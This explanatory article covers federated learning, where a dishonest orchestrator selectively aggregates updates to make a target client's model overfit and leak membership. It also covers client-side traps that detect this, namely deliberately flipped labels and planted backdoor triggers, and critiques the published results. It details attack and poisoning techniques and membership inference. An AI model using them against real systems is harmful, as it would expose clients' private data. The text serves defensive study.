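# How clients in federated learning can use trap inputs to detect a manipulated global model

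## What can an orchestrator do to a single client, and why is it hard to see?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many parties without any of them handing over their data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server, the orchestrator, which combines the copies and sends the result back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind phones, which hold private photos and typed messages. A recent survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), lists finance and healthcare among the sectors now adopting it.

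Clients keep their raw data, but McMahan and colleagues concede that clients must still place some trust in the server. A client sees only the update it sends and the model it receives, not the other clients' updates or how the server combines them. An orchestrator can therefore send one client a different model from the one everybody else receives, and can choose that model so that the client's next update reveals more of its data.

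One proposed remedy is for the client to set a trap by planting a secret signal in its own training, such as a few deliberately wrong labels, and then checking for that signal in the returned model. If the orchestrator averaged honestly, the other clients' updates should have removed most of the signal. The main study of such traps is *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026), and there is little other published evidence.

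### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server picks some clients, usually at random, and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights, $w_t$. Client *k* makes several passes over its $n_k$ training examples, adjusts the weights a little after each small batch, and returns the new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more examples count for more:

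$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples across the clients taking part. This is federated averaging, or FedAvg.

Three clients, A, B and C, train a model with a single weight, currently 0.50. They have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after local training they return 0.90, 0.40 and 0.60. The server weights each value by the client's share of the examples, computes 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.57, and sends 0.57 to all three. A's training raised the weight by 0.40, but only a tenth of that increase, 0.04, remains in the result. Every trap depends on this weakening, which is called dilution.

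Many systems do something more elaborate than averaging. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, start from the observation that FedAvg is one member of a larger family, which they call FedOpt. The server subtracts the old model from each returned one and averages the differences, which gives an average movement $\Delta_t$. FedAvg adds that movement to the old model as it stands. The other members of the family treat $-\Delta_t$ as a "pseudo-gradient" and feed it to an optimiser that runs on the server. FedAdam, for instance, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past movements ($m_t$) and one of their squares ($v_t$):

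$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\Delta_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\Delta_t^2$$

The server then moves the weight by a learning rate η times $m_t$, divided by roughly the square root of $v_t$ (a small constant keeps the division stable). The server stores $m_t$ and $v_t$ because, as *FDA-Opt* (2025) explains, clients usually have too little data for reliable statistics and often keep nothing from one round to the next.

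This makes the server's work less transparent to the client. Suppose the three clients above are in their first round of FedAdam, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99, η = 0.1 and a negligible stabilising constant. The average movement of all three is 0.07, and A's movement alone is 0.40. FedAdam takes the weight from 0.50 to 0.60 in both cases, because the division cancels the size of the movement and leaves only its direction. In a real network the two models would still differ, because A's update and the average push many of the weights in opposite directions. But A can no longer work out from its own update what an honest server should have returned.

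### Clients with different data

Even an unmanipulated average can fit a particular client badly. People type different things and hospitals see different patients, so one client's data seldom resemble all clients' data combined. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples are random draws from one common pool, and non-IID when they are not. McMahan and colleagues note that when data are non-IID, a client's own loss (the measure of error that training reduces) may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the loss over all clients.

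Researchers usually create non-IID clients from an ordinary dataset by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of proportions. A single concentration parameter α sets how much the mixes vary, from every client getting the same mix when α is very large to each client holding examples of only one class when α is near zero.

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, tested eight values of α on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 100 clients with 500 images each. When the clients' data was highly skewed and five clients reported in each round, the accuracy of plain FedAvg fell to around 35%, while a version with momentum on the server stayed above 75%. A model trained centrally reached 86.0%. The training error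 also fluctuated more as the clients' data grew less alike.

Researchers have no agreed threshold for a "low" α. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. El Mestari and colleagues vary α between 0.1 and 1.0 to test how much heterogeneity disrupts their traps.

Manipulation is hard for a client to see because the obvious warning signs have innocent explanations. Honest training on skewed data also produces returned models that do badly on the client's own data or change erratically between rounds. It also produces models that fit the client's data suspiciously well, if no other client holds similar data to pull the shared weights elsewhere.

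### Two aggregations instead of one

The orchestrator in *Poison to Detect* keeps to the protocol with most clients and breaks it with a few. Write $S^t$ for the set of *N* clients selected in round *t*, $W_i^t$ for the model that client *i* sends in, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the aggregation rule, such as FedAvg. An honest orchestrator computes

$$W_{\text{global}}^t = \mathcal{A}\big(\{W_i^t\}_{i \in S^t}\big)$$

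and returns it to everyone. The dishonest one also picks a smaller set of targets, $S_{\text{mal}}^t \subset S^t$, with *n* < *N* members, and computes

$$\tilde{W}_{\text{global}}^t = \mathcal{A}\big(\{W_i^t\}_{i \in S_{\text{mal}}^t}\big)$$

The orchestrator aggregates twice, then sends the first model to the untargeted clients and the second to the targets. This lets training continue normally for the untargeted clients, and the orchestrator still ends up with a useful shared model.

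Selective aggregation is the general term for combining only some of the updates, or weighting them unfairly, while claiming to combine them all. When it makes the chosen clients' models memorise those clients' own data, El Mestari and colleagues speak of targeted overfitting. They study two forms:

- In the single-target attack (their Scenario I), the target set is one client, the same one in every round: $S_{\text{mal}}^t = \{i^*\}$ for all *t*.
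- In the group-target attack (Scenario II), it is a fixed subset of several clients: $S_{\text{mal}}^t = S_{\text{mal}}$ for all *t*.

In the three-client example under FedAvg, a single-target attack on A returns A's own value, 0.90. A group-target attack on A and B returns 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.525. This is close to the honest 0.57, even though A's share of the result has risen from a tenth to a quarter. The group attack is subtler and harder to detect with traps.

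The orchestrator doesn't need to do anything more to cause overfitting. After a single-target round, A starts its next round of training from its own weights, so it is in effect training alone while it appears to be part of a federation. Clients in the study make four or six passes over their data per round. Over ten rounds, that makes 40 or 60 passes over the same examples, with no other client's data to help the model generalise.

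An orchestrator might also switch the attack on and off. El Mestari and colleagues treat this periodic targeting as a special case of the two forms above and test only the constant versions. The omission matters because an intermittent attack gives the client fewer manipulated rounds in which to notice anything, and the honest rounds in between would partly undo the memorisation.

The threat model (what the attacker and the defender can do) also assumes that the orchestrator sees each client's update separately and in readable form, with no cryptographic scheme hiding it, and that the target takes part in every round. The second assumption suits what Reddi and colleagues call the cross-silo setting, in which a modest number of institutions join nearly every round and can keep records between rounds. It suits the cross-device setting much less, because the server there selects a small fraction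 of a large population of phones each round, so selecting the same phone every time would itself be suspicious.

The third assumption is that clients cannot talk to one another, so every message a client receives comes from the orchestrator. If A and C could compare the models they received, or even short checksums of them, they would detect a double aggregation immediately, and A would need no trap. But two targets in the same group would still see matching models. The assumption is realistic when clients are strangers, as phone users are. It is less clearly realistic for five hospitals that signed a contract together, and they should probably compare models before they consider poisoning their own training data.

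El Mestari and colleagues argue that targeted overfitting is harder to spot than cruder manipulation, such as overwriting the model's parameters. One of their reasons, that the cruder attacks need elevated privileges on the server, is not very convincing, because an orchestrator that computes the returned model already controls every number in it. Their statistical argument is better. A selectively aggregated model comes from applying the normal aggregation rule to genuine updates, so it looks like something that honest training on non-IID data could have produced. Measuring the distance between the sent and returned models is also inconclusive when the server runs an adaptive optimiser.

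### What the target loses

An overfitted model performs better on its training examples than on new ones. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a particular record, such as a patient's scan, uses this difference to guess whether the record was in the training data. If the training set consists of people with a certain disease, membership reveals the patient's diagnosis. The simplest version of the attack guesses that the record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold.

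The usual score for such an attack is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false ones as the threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

El Mestari and colleagues ran a threshold attack of this kind against the target client's model after honest aggregation and again after malicious aggregation. They used the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), EUROSAT (satellite pictures of land use) and PATHMNIST (biomedical images). They also report the generalisation gap, which is usually the loss on unseen data minus the loss on training data. Their appendix adapts it to the federated case as the loss on other clients' data minus the loss on the target's data.

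| Dataset | AUC, honest | AUC, malicious | Gap, honest | Gap, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.511 | 0.701 | 0.048 | 0.856 |
| EUROSAT | 0.504 | 0.655 | 0.161 | 0.740 |
| PATHMNIST | 0.751 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 2.619 |

On MNIST and EUROSAT, the attack does little better than chance under honest aggregation and becomes moderately informative under malicious aggregation. On PATHMNIST, malicious aggregation makes it nearly perfect. But even under honest aggregation, the PATHMNIST AUC is 0.751, which is higher than the AUC for either of the other datasets under malicious aggregation. A client with that sort of data and model leaks a good deal even to an honest orchestrator, and no trap will warn it, because the orchestrator has done nothing dishonest.

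Part of the gap may also reflect differences in the clients' class mixes rather than memorisation, because the appendix defines it as a comparison between two populations of data. To adjust for this, El Mestari and colleagues subtract the same gap for untargeted clients and call the result amplification. They interpret persistently positive values as a sign that the model preferentially memorises the target's data over other clients' data.

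These measurements cover only membership. The paper also says that overfitting increases the danger of data reconstruction and model inversion (attacks that recover the training examples, or typical features of them), but it cites earlier literature for this. The membership measurements were added after the 2025 preprint of *Poison to Detect* by El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, which defined the same attack and the same traps.

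One objection to this threat is that the orchestrator already receives the client's update in the clear every round, so it seems to have little reason to run a second aggregation. An older experiment gives a partial answer. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) measured how often a central server could correctly tell whether an example was in the training data when clients trained a large image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. A server that only observed the individual updates was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

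Nasr and colleagues then had the server alter the model's weights before sending it out, to raise the error on the records it was testing for. If a client held one of those records, its next round of training sharply reduced the error on it, which revealed that the record was in the client's data. The attack's accuracy rose to 82.1%. It reached 87.3% when the server also isolated the client from the others' updates, which is essentially the single-target attack.

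In that experiment, isolating the client gave the attacker about eight percentage points more than passive observation, which already accounted for most of the leak. A client that detects selective aggregation and leaves escapes the extra exposure, but the orchestrator still has the updates the client already sent.

### What a trap can test

Selective aggregation is one of several ways a client can end up with a bad model. The orchestrator may leave the client's update out of the average. It may skip aggregation and write the parameters itself, for instance so that the client's next update leaks private data. An honest orchestrator may also distribute a bad model because another client is malicious. Raj and colleagues describe a large family of these poisoning attacks, in which participants corrupt their own data or updates to damage the shared model or change its behaviour for some purpose.

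A trap measures only how much of the client's own signal is left in the returned model, so it suits attacks that give the client's update far too much weight, such as targeted overfitting. If the orchestrator left the update out, the signal should be missing, but honest averaging in a large federation also dilutes it almost to nothing, so a missing signal is weak evidence. Omitting another client's update shows up only as a rise in the client's own share. With 20 equal clients, dropping one raises each remaining client's share from 1/20 to 1/19, a change too small for a trap to distinguish from noise. A trap can't reliably detect rewritten parameters either, because the rewriting may erase the planted signal or leave it intact. It also misses poisoning by another client, because an orchestrator that faithfully averages a poisoned update still treats the trap-setter's update correctly.

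The vocabulary around these methods is confusing because attacks and defences share words and techniques. El Mestari and colleagues use label flipping as a defence, while Raj and colleagues' survey describes it as a standard attack by malicious participants. The two uses differ in purpose and scale. Here, a *trap input* is a sample that an honest client deliberately mislabels or marks so that the model's later behaviour on it shows how the orchestrator treated the client's update. A *canary* is a related tool from privacy auditing. It is an unusual record that an auditor inserts into the training data to measure how strongly the finished model has memorised it, and it can give a worrying result even when every party was honest. *Trap weights* are parameters that a malicious server sets so that a client's update exposes individual training examples.

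El Mestari and colleagues simulated all their attacks, using public datasets and at most 50 clients. They report no incident in which the orchestrator of a working system did this to a client. They argue that clients should check the global model because of what the orchestrator's position allows it to do.

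## How does a deliberately wrong label expose selective aggregation?

The simplest trap is label flipping, which malicious clients also use as an attack. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) classifies it as a targeted poisoning attack. For the attack to work, the false labels must influence the shared model after averaging.

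In El Mestari and colleagues' method, an honest client expects averaging to cancel out the effect of its deliberately false labels. If the returned model still predicts those labels, the client suspects selective aggregation.

### Planting the labels

In each round in which it runs the test, the client does the following:

1. It counts its training samples in each class and picks the least frequent class, $c^*$.
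2. It selects a fraction of the samples in that class at random, rounding the number down. This fraction is the flip ratio, $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ (unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter α).
3. It relabels each selected sample with the next class in the numbering, $c' = (c^* + 1) \bmod K$, where *K* is the number of classes. With handwritten digits, a 4 becomes a 5 and a 9 becomes a 0, so the new label is always wrong.
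4. It trains on all its data, including the flipped samples, and measures how often its model gives them the planted label.
5. It sends its update, waits for the returned model, and measures that model on the same flipped samples.

Suppose a client has 1,000 images in ten classes, and the rarest class has 60. With a flip ratio of 10%, the client mislabels 6 images and leaves the other 994 labels unchanged.

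El Mestari and colleagues choose the rarest class because it disturbs the overall training least and is less likely to trigger a server's defences against poisoned updates. The arithmetic supports the first reason. The rarest of *K* classes can't hold more than 1/*K* of the client's data, so the mislabelled share is at most $\alpha_{\text{flip}}/K$. In the example, that limit is 1% and the actual share is 0.6%. If the client's most common class had 250 images, flipping a tenth of them would mislabel 25.

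The disadvantage is that the trap may be very small. If the rarest class has only nine images, a tenth of them rounds down to zero and the client has no trap. This is a problem for non-IID clients, who often hold only a few examples of some classes. They would have to raise the flip ratio or pick a more common class.

The local model also needs several passes over the data to learn the flipped labels, typically four to seven according to El Mestari and colleagues. In the example, 54 correctly labelled images of the same class train the model towards the true label. A network can usually learn what those 54 have in common faster than it can memorise six exceptions, so after a single pass it may still give all six their true labels. An update sent at that point would contain no signal from the trap.

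### The Poison Effectiveness Score

The client compares its two measurements by subtraction. If $M_{\text{local}}$ is its own model after local training, $M_{\text{agg}}$ is the returned model and $D_{\text{flip}}$ is the set of flipped samples, the Poison Effectiveness Score (PES) is

$$\text{PES} = \text{Acc}(M_{\text{local}}, D_{\text{flip}}) - \text{Acc}(M_{\text{agg}}, D_{\text{flip}})$$

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the planted labels, so a model that classifies the flipped images correctly scores zero. The name PES is also a little misleading, because a high score means the poison has lost its effect.

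Suppose the client's own model gives the planted label to 5 of the 6 flipped images, an accuracy of 5/6.

- In an honest round, the returned model gives the planted label to none of them. The PES is 5/6 − 0 = 0.83.
- In a single-target round under plain averaging, the returned model gives the planted label to the same 5 images. The PES is 5/6 − 5/6 = 0.

The client raises an alarm when the PES falls below a threshold, $\tau_{\text{pes}}$. El Mestari and colleagues propose setting it at a low quantile of the scores seen under honest aggregation, so that few honest rounds would trigger an alarm. But with six flipped images, the score can only move in steps of one sixth. Thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 give the same result because no score lies between 0 and 0.17. Flipping 35% of the class instead would give 21 images and steps of about 0.05.

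Why does honest averaging correct the wrong labels? Consider one flipped image and five clients with equal amounts of data. Each client's model computes a score for every class and chooses the highest. Say that the trap-setter's model scores the planted label 2 points above the true one, while the other four models, which trained only on correct labels for that class, score it 3 points below. If the classifier is linear, averaging the weights also averages these margins:

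$$\frac{2 + 4 \times (-3)}{5} = -2$$

The honest model therefore outputs the true label. A single-target attack leaves the margin at +2, so the model still outputs the wrong one. In a deep network, averaging the weights only roughly averages the outputs, but the other clients' updates still shift the answer in the same direction.

A low PES can also occur because the local model never learned the flipped labels. In that case, both the local model and the model an honest orchestrator returns have zero accuracy on those labels, so the PES is zero and the client would wrongly accuse the orchestrator. The client can avoid this by checking the local accuracy first and ignoring any round in which it is low. The decision rule El Mestari and colleagues publish uses only the difference between the two accuracies, without this check.

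Their discussion of the results sometimes gets the direction of the score wrong. They describe a verified honest client's scores as "consistently low" and take this as evidence that false alarms are rare, although low scores trigger alarms under their own rule. They also write that a lower threshold makes the test more sensitive, but it makes alarms rarer. These are probably slips in wording, because the definition, the decision rule and the plot captions all agree. In their 2025 preprint, El Mestari and colleagues also expect a lower PES from a dishonestly aggregated model than from an honest one.

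### How the study tested its traps

El Mestari and colleagues used one experimental design for all their traps. The main experiments used five image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, PATHMNIST and EUROSAT. They used a Dirichlet distribution to make the clients' data non-IID.

| Experiment | Clients | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Small, single-target | 5 | 1 |
| Small, group-target | 7 | 3 |
| Larger, single-target | 20 or 50 | 1 |
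| Larger, group-target | 20 | 2 |
| Larger, group-target | 50 | 4 |

The small experiments represent the cross-silo setting. For the larger ones, El Mestari and colleagues replaced CIFAR-100 with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, to save training time. EUROSAT was too small to divide among 50 clients, so they used 10 and 20 clients instead.

For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the clients trained a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers, a 128-unit layer and a final classifier. For the other datasets, they trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. In each round, every client made four passes over its data for MNIST and PATHMNIST, and six for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EUROSAT. These counts are within the range that label flipping requires.

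To measure false alarms as well as detections, the study computed the scores for untargeted clients too, since any alarm they raise is false.

### Results with a single target

With one target among five clients, label flipping detected the attack in round 1 on all five datasets. This result shows little without the false-alarm rate, because a test that raises an alarm in every round would also detect every attack in round 1. The paper contradicts itself about that rate.

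El Mestari and colleagues report the test's accuracy in two tables, one in the main text and one in an appendix. Accuracy here means the share of all rounds, attacked and honest, that the test classifies correctly. Both tables give the same threshold, a PES below 0.01, but the accuracies differ on three of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, main text | Accuracy, appendix | Honest rounds flagged, main text | Honest rounds flagged, appendix |
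|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | none | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 23 of 24 | none |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.707 | 0.931 | 17 of 29 | 4 of 29 |
| PATHMNIST | 0.970 | 0.970 | 1 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| EUROSAT | 0.842 | 0.974 | 6 of 19 | 1 of 19 |

The last two columns are reconstructed and give the smallest whole numbers of rounds that reproduce the published scores. The real experiments may have used multiples of these numbers. The reconstruction is possible because the main text also reports recall (the share of attacked rounds that raise an alarm) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Recall is 1.000 on every dataset, so every error is a false alarm.

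For CIFAR-10, whether the trap works depends on which of the two tables is used. The trap makes no mistakes according to the appendix figures, but according to the main-text figures it flags nearly every honest round, so a client that followed it would leave an honest federation straight away. CIFAR-100 is less extreme, but its main-text figures still imply false alarms in more than half of honest rounds.

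The paper doesn't explain the difference. The appendix table uses the best threshold for each dataset, which would normally explain better numbers, but the best threshold for label flipping is the same 0.01 on all five datasets. The two tables may come from different runs, or one may list the wrong threshold. The surrounding text doesn't resolve this, because the main text describes accuracies of 0.7 to nearly 1.0 "except CIFAR-10", while the appendix singles out CIFAR-10 as a dataset with no errors. The preprint has the same conflict. El Mestari and colleagues have published their code, so another group could rerun the experiment to check which figures are right.

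The abstract has a similar problem with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

El Mestari and colleagues claim in the PDF that their traps detect single-target attacks within one or two rounds with F1 scores "up to 0.7", but the abstract on the journal's web page has "exceeding 0.7". For label flipping, "up to 0.7" understates the results in either table, since most of the scores are above 0.7 and some reach 1.000. "Exceeding 0.7" agrees with the appendix, where the lowest label-flip score is 0.935, but not with the main text, where the CIFAR-10 score is 0.676.

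An F1 score near 0.7 would be unimpressive here in any case. If half the rounds are attacked, a test that always raises an alarm has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. The main-text result for CIFAR-10 is barely above that.

A separate experiment on MNIST with 20 clients is more encouraging. El Mestari and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.01 and measured F1 over the first ten rounds at three degrees of data skew. Label flipping scored 0.84 when the clients' data differed most (Dirichlet α = 0.1) and 1.0 at both α = 0.5 and α = 1.0. They attribute the higher scores on less skewed data to the clients' models drifting apart less during local training. If the experiment had equal numbers of attacked and honest rounds and the test missed no attack, a score of 0.84 means that almost four in ten honest rounds raised an alarm. MNIST is the easiest of the datasets,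 so the perfect scores may not carry over to photographs or medical images.

### What the trap adds to comparing weights

Recall is perfect because a single-target attack under plain averaging returns exactly the model that the target sent, as in the three-client example. Both terms of the PES then measure the same model on the same images, so their difference is exactly zero. This holds for any dataset and any choice of flipped samples, even if the local model learned none of the planted labels, so any positive threshold catches every attacked round. El Mestari and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that this is the easiest attack to detect, because "there is no aggregation performed at all".

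A client in this position can instead compare the weights it receives with a saved copy of the weights it sent. If millions of numbers match exactly, the orchestrator has returned the client's own model. A true average of several different updates would almost never produce such a match, so this check would have avoided the false alarms in both tables. It also needs no threshold, mislabelled data or extra passes over the training set.

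The single-target results under plain averaging are therefore weak evidence for label flipping. They show how often an honest round produces a score near zero, but the detections follow from the definition of the score. The group-target attack is a harder test because the returned model differs from the target's own model even under plain averaging. Label flipping does worse on this test.

The case for the trap is stronger when the server uses an adaptive optimiser, because the server then takes a step of its own and the returned weights don't match the ones the target sent, even in a single-target attack. El Mestari and colleagues argue that distance-based checks fail completely in this case, since the distance between the sent and returned models is never zero and varies from round to round whether or not the aggregation is honest. They report no measurements of such a check.

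A model with two weights shows what the trap can add. The first weight, currently 0.50, mostly determines ordinary classification. The second is currently 0, and the model gives the flipped images the planted label if it is positive and the true label if it is negative. Client A's training moves the first weight by +0.40 and the second by +0.20. Across all clients, the first weight moves by an average of +0.07 and the second by −0.05, because the other clients have correct labels for that class.

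In the first round of FedAdam, with the settings from the earlier example, each weight moves by 0.10 in the direction of the average movement, however large or small that average is.

| | First weight | Second weight | Distance from A's model | Answer on flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A sent | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | planted label |
| Returned, honest | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.42 | true label |
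| Returned, single-target | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.32 | planted label |

Neither returned model matches the one A sent, and A can't tell whether a distance of 0.32 is suspicious. But A knows which wrong answers it planted. The honest model no longer gives those answers, so its PES is 1, while the manipulated model still gives them, so its PES is 0. The trap works here because A can check the model's answers on particular images without having to predict its exact weights.

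A could do without planted labels if it knew the optimiser's settings and stored averages. It could then calculate what a single-target round would return and look for an exact match. But the orchestrator controls both the settings and the averages, and a dishonest one could misreport them.

In a real network, memorising six exceptions may depend on small, coordinated changes to thousands of weights, and FedAdam rescales each weight's movement separately. The server's step could therefore destroy some of the planted signal even when it used only the target's update. The PES would then rise above zero in an attacked round, and the client could miss the attack. Because the trap can both raise false alarms and miss attacks under an adaptive optimiser, its recall has to be measured.

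The published evidence on this point is limited. El Mestari and colleagues ran label flipping with FedOpt, the family of methods that includes FedAdam, in the larger cohorts of up to 50 clients. They report the results only as plots of the PES in each round, without accuracy, precision or recall. They conclude that the method identifies targeted overfitting reliably, although the scores of targeted and untargeted clients move closer together as the number of clients grows. They don't state which aggregation rule they used for the detailed tables, so readers can't tell from those tables how well label flipping performs in the setting where comparing weights fails.

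## What does a planted backdoor trigger reveal?

Label flipping relies on the other clients' correctly labelled images to undo the planted labels. A backdoor trigger is a small pattern that the other clients' images don't contain, such as a white patch in one corner. A model that has learned the trigger gives one chosen label to any image containing it. Attackers plant triggers to control a model's answers later, but an honest client can plant one during its own training and check whether the returned model still responds to it.

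Researchers disagree about what a surviving trigger shows. El Mestari and colleagues treat it as a sign that the orchestrator favoured the client's update. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) treats it as evidence that the orchestrator included the update at all. Both interpretations can be right, because clients in the two schemes plant the trigger at very different strengths.

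### Planting and reading the trigger

In El Mestari and colleagues' version, the client works as follows:

1. It chooses a pattern and a target label, $y_\tau$. In their EUROSAT example, the pattern is a white rectangle in the bottom right corner.
2. It takes some of its samples, stamps the pattern on each and gives them all the target label.
3. It trains on these samples together with its clean data, and sends its update.
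4. It runs the returned model on the stamped samples and counts how many get the target label.

The Trigger Influence Score is the share that do:

$$\mathcal{S} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{trigger}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{trigger}}} \mathbb{1}\big[M_{\text{agg}}(x) = y_\tau\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{trigger}}$ is the set of stamped samples, $M_{\text{agg}}$ is the returned model, and the bracket equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. With 45 hits among 50 samples, the score is 0.90. The client raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold θ.

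Unlike the Poison Effectiveness Score, this score doesn't require the client to measure its own model before sending the update, which cuts the running time by nearly half. If local training fails to teach the model the planted signal, a client using label flipping accuses an honest orchestrator, whereas with a trigger the score stays low and the client misses an attack.

The client should leave out samples that already belong to the target class, which the published procedure doesn't mention. If 15 of the 50 stamped pictures belong to that class, an unmanipulated model that labels them correctly scores 0.30 without responding to the patch. This could easily happen to a client with non-IID data in which one class is very common.

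### Setting the threshold

A client with no record of honest rounds can calculate a threshold. El Mestari and colleagues suggest treating each stamped sample as an independent coin toss that lands on the target label with a base rate $p_0$, for example 1/*C* for *C* classes. The number of hits among *m* samples then follows a binomial distribution. The client chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, $f_{\text{FP}}$, and finds the smallest number of hits that chance would produce no more often than that:

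$$\theta = \frac{k^*}{m}, \qquad k^* = \min\{k : \Pr[\text{Bin}(m, p_0) \ge k] \le f_{\text{FP}}\}$$

With 50 stamped samples and ten classes, chance produces 10 or more hits in 2.5% of honest rounds and 11 or more in 0.94%. If the tolerable false-alarm rate is 1%, the threshold is therefore 11 hits, a hit rate of 0.22.

This calculation assumes that an honest average keeps nothing of the trigger. If it keeps enough to raise the hit rate from 0.1 to 0.2, the same threshold gives a false alarm in 42% of honest rounds, and at a hit rate of 0.3, in 92%. The tosses also aren't independent, because all 50 samples carry the same patch and go through the same model. If the patch changes the model's prediction on one picture, it probably does so on many others.

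The base rate can also be too high, because a good classifier doesn't assign labels at random and may give the target label to only 2% of pictures from other classes. The binomial rule would then set the threshold at 5 hits, or 0.10, and a client that kept it at 0.22 would miss weaker signs of bias towards the target label.

As an alternative, El Mestari and colleagues use a quantile of the scores from honest rounds, as they do for label flipping, but here they use a high one, such as the 95th percentile. This avoids the assumptions about coin tosses, but the client has to know that those rounds were honest. An orchestrator that attacks from the first round would contaminate the scores.

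### Results with a single target

With one target among five clients, the trigger test detected the attack in round 1 on PATHMNIST and in round 2 on the other four datasets. El Mestari and colleagues again report the test's accuracy in two tables, one in the main text with a threshold of 0.9 for every dataset and one in the appendix with the best threshold for each.

| Dataset | Accuracy at 0.9, main text | Honest rounds flagged at 0.9 | Best accuracy, appendix | Best threshold |
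|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.550 | 8 of 10 | 0.950 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 4 of 25 | 0.980 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 28 of 30 | 0.983 | 0.9 |
| PATHMNIST | 0.629 | 13 of 18 | 0.971 | 0.99 |
| EUROSAT | 0.625 | 14 of 20 | 0.975 | 0.95 |

The flagged rounds are a reconstruction, made in the same way as for label flipping.

At the best thresholds, the test classifies 95% to 98% of rounds correctly. On every dataset except CIFAR-10, the figures are consistent with one missed attack and no false alarms. The CIFAR-10 scores are rounded too much to tell. The missed attack probably came in round 1, before the client's model had fully learned the trigger. Under plain averaging, a single-target attack sends the client back its own model, so the score in an attacked round only measures how well that model learned the trigger during the client's own training.

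But El Mestari and colleagues chose these thresholds by testing which worked best on rounds already labelled as honest or attacked, which a real client can't do. At the common threshold of 0.9, the test does little better than chance on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and almost all its errors are false alarms.

The two tables also can't both be right. For CIFAR-100, they give accuracies of 0.517 and 0.983 at the same threshold. For CIFAR-10, the appendix implies at most one false alarm in 50 rounds at a threshold of 0.7, which is inconsistent with four at 0.9 because raising the threshold can only remove alarms. For the other three datasets, the tables are compatible only if most honest scores fall in a narrow band. On EUROSAT, 14 of the 20 honest scores would have to lie between 0.9 and 0.95.

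If the main-text figures are even roughly right, honest averaging left the trigger almost intact in most rounds. Under the binomial assumption, an honest model would almost never assign the target label to 90% of the stamped samples, but on MNIST it apparently did so in eight rounds out of ten.

### Why an honest average might keep the trigger

The clients in the experiment all used the same pattern and the same target label, which may explain these scores. El Mestari and colleagues present this shared setup as an advantage when the orchestrator attacks several clients together, because the shared signal then survives better in the malicious average, but it should also survive better in an honest average.

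In the five-client example from label flipping, one client's margin of +2 for the planted label was outweighed by the other four clients' margins of −3. If all five clients plant the same trigger, each model has a margin of +2 for the target label on stamped pictures, and so does the averaged model. Four clients planting it would be enough, since the average margin would be (4 × 2 − 3)/5 = +1.

This is an inference, because El Mestari and colleagues don't state how many untargeted clients planted the trigger. But they computed scores for untargeted clients, and those scores make little sense unless the clients had planted something. If the inference is right, the main-text table shows more false alarms than a client with a private trigger would face. The shared trigger is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that clients can't communicate, since they would have to agree on it beforehand.

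A separate experiment with 20 clients on MNIST is consistent with this. The best threshold rose from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.30 as the clients' data became more alike, but stayed far below the 0.99 that worked best with five clients. El Mestari and colleagues designated one honest client besides the target to monitor false alarms. If only those two planted the trigger, honest averaging would have diluted it tenfold. The lowest threshold, 0.05, is below the base rate of 0.1 for random guessing, so a calculated threshold of 0.22 would have been too high in that case.

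A private trigger could still build up if the client plants it in every round. Suppose there are five clients, the trigger's strength is 1 after the client's own training, and the other four clients neither strengthen nor weaken it. After one honest round, the trigger has a strength of 0.2 in the averaged model. In the next round, the client restores its copy to 1 while the others start from 0.2, so the average rises to 0.36. After ten rounds, it reaches 0.89. If the other clients' training instead halves the trigger's strength each round, the average settles at about 0.33 with five clients and 0.10 with 20.

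How quickly clean training erases a trigger therefore matters as much as the number of clients, but El Mestari and colleagues don't measure it. They also leave the trigger out of their main scaling experiments because it typically needs more passes over the local data than the other traps. So they report no trigger results for 50 clients or for FedOpt, where comparing weights fails and a trap would be most useful.

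### A trigger that should survive

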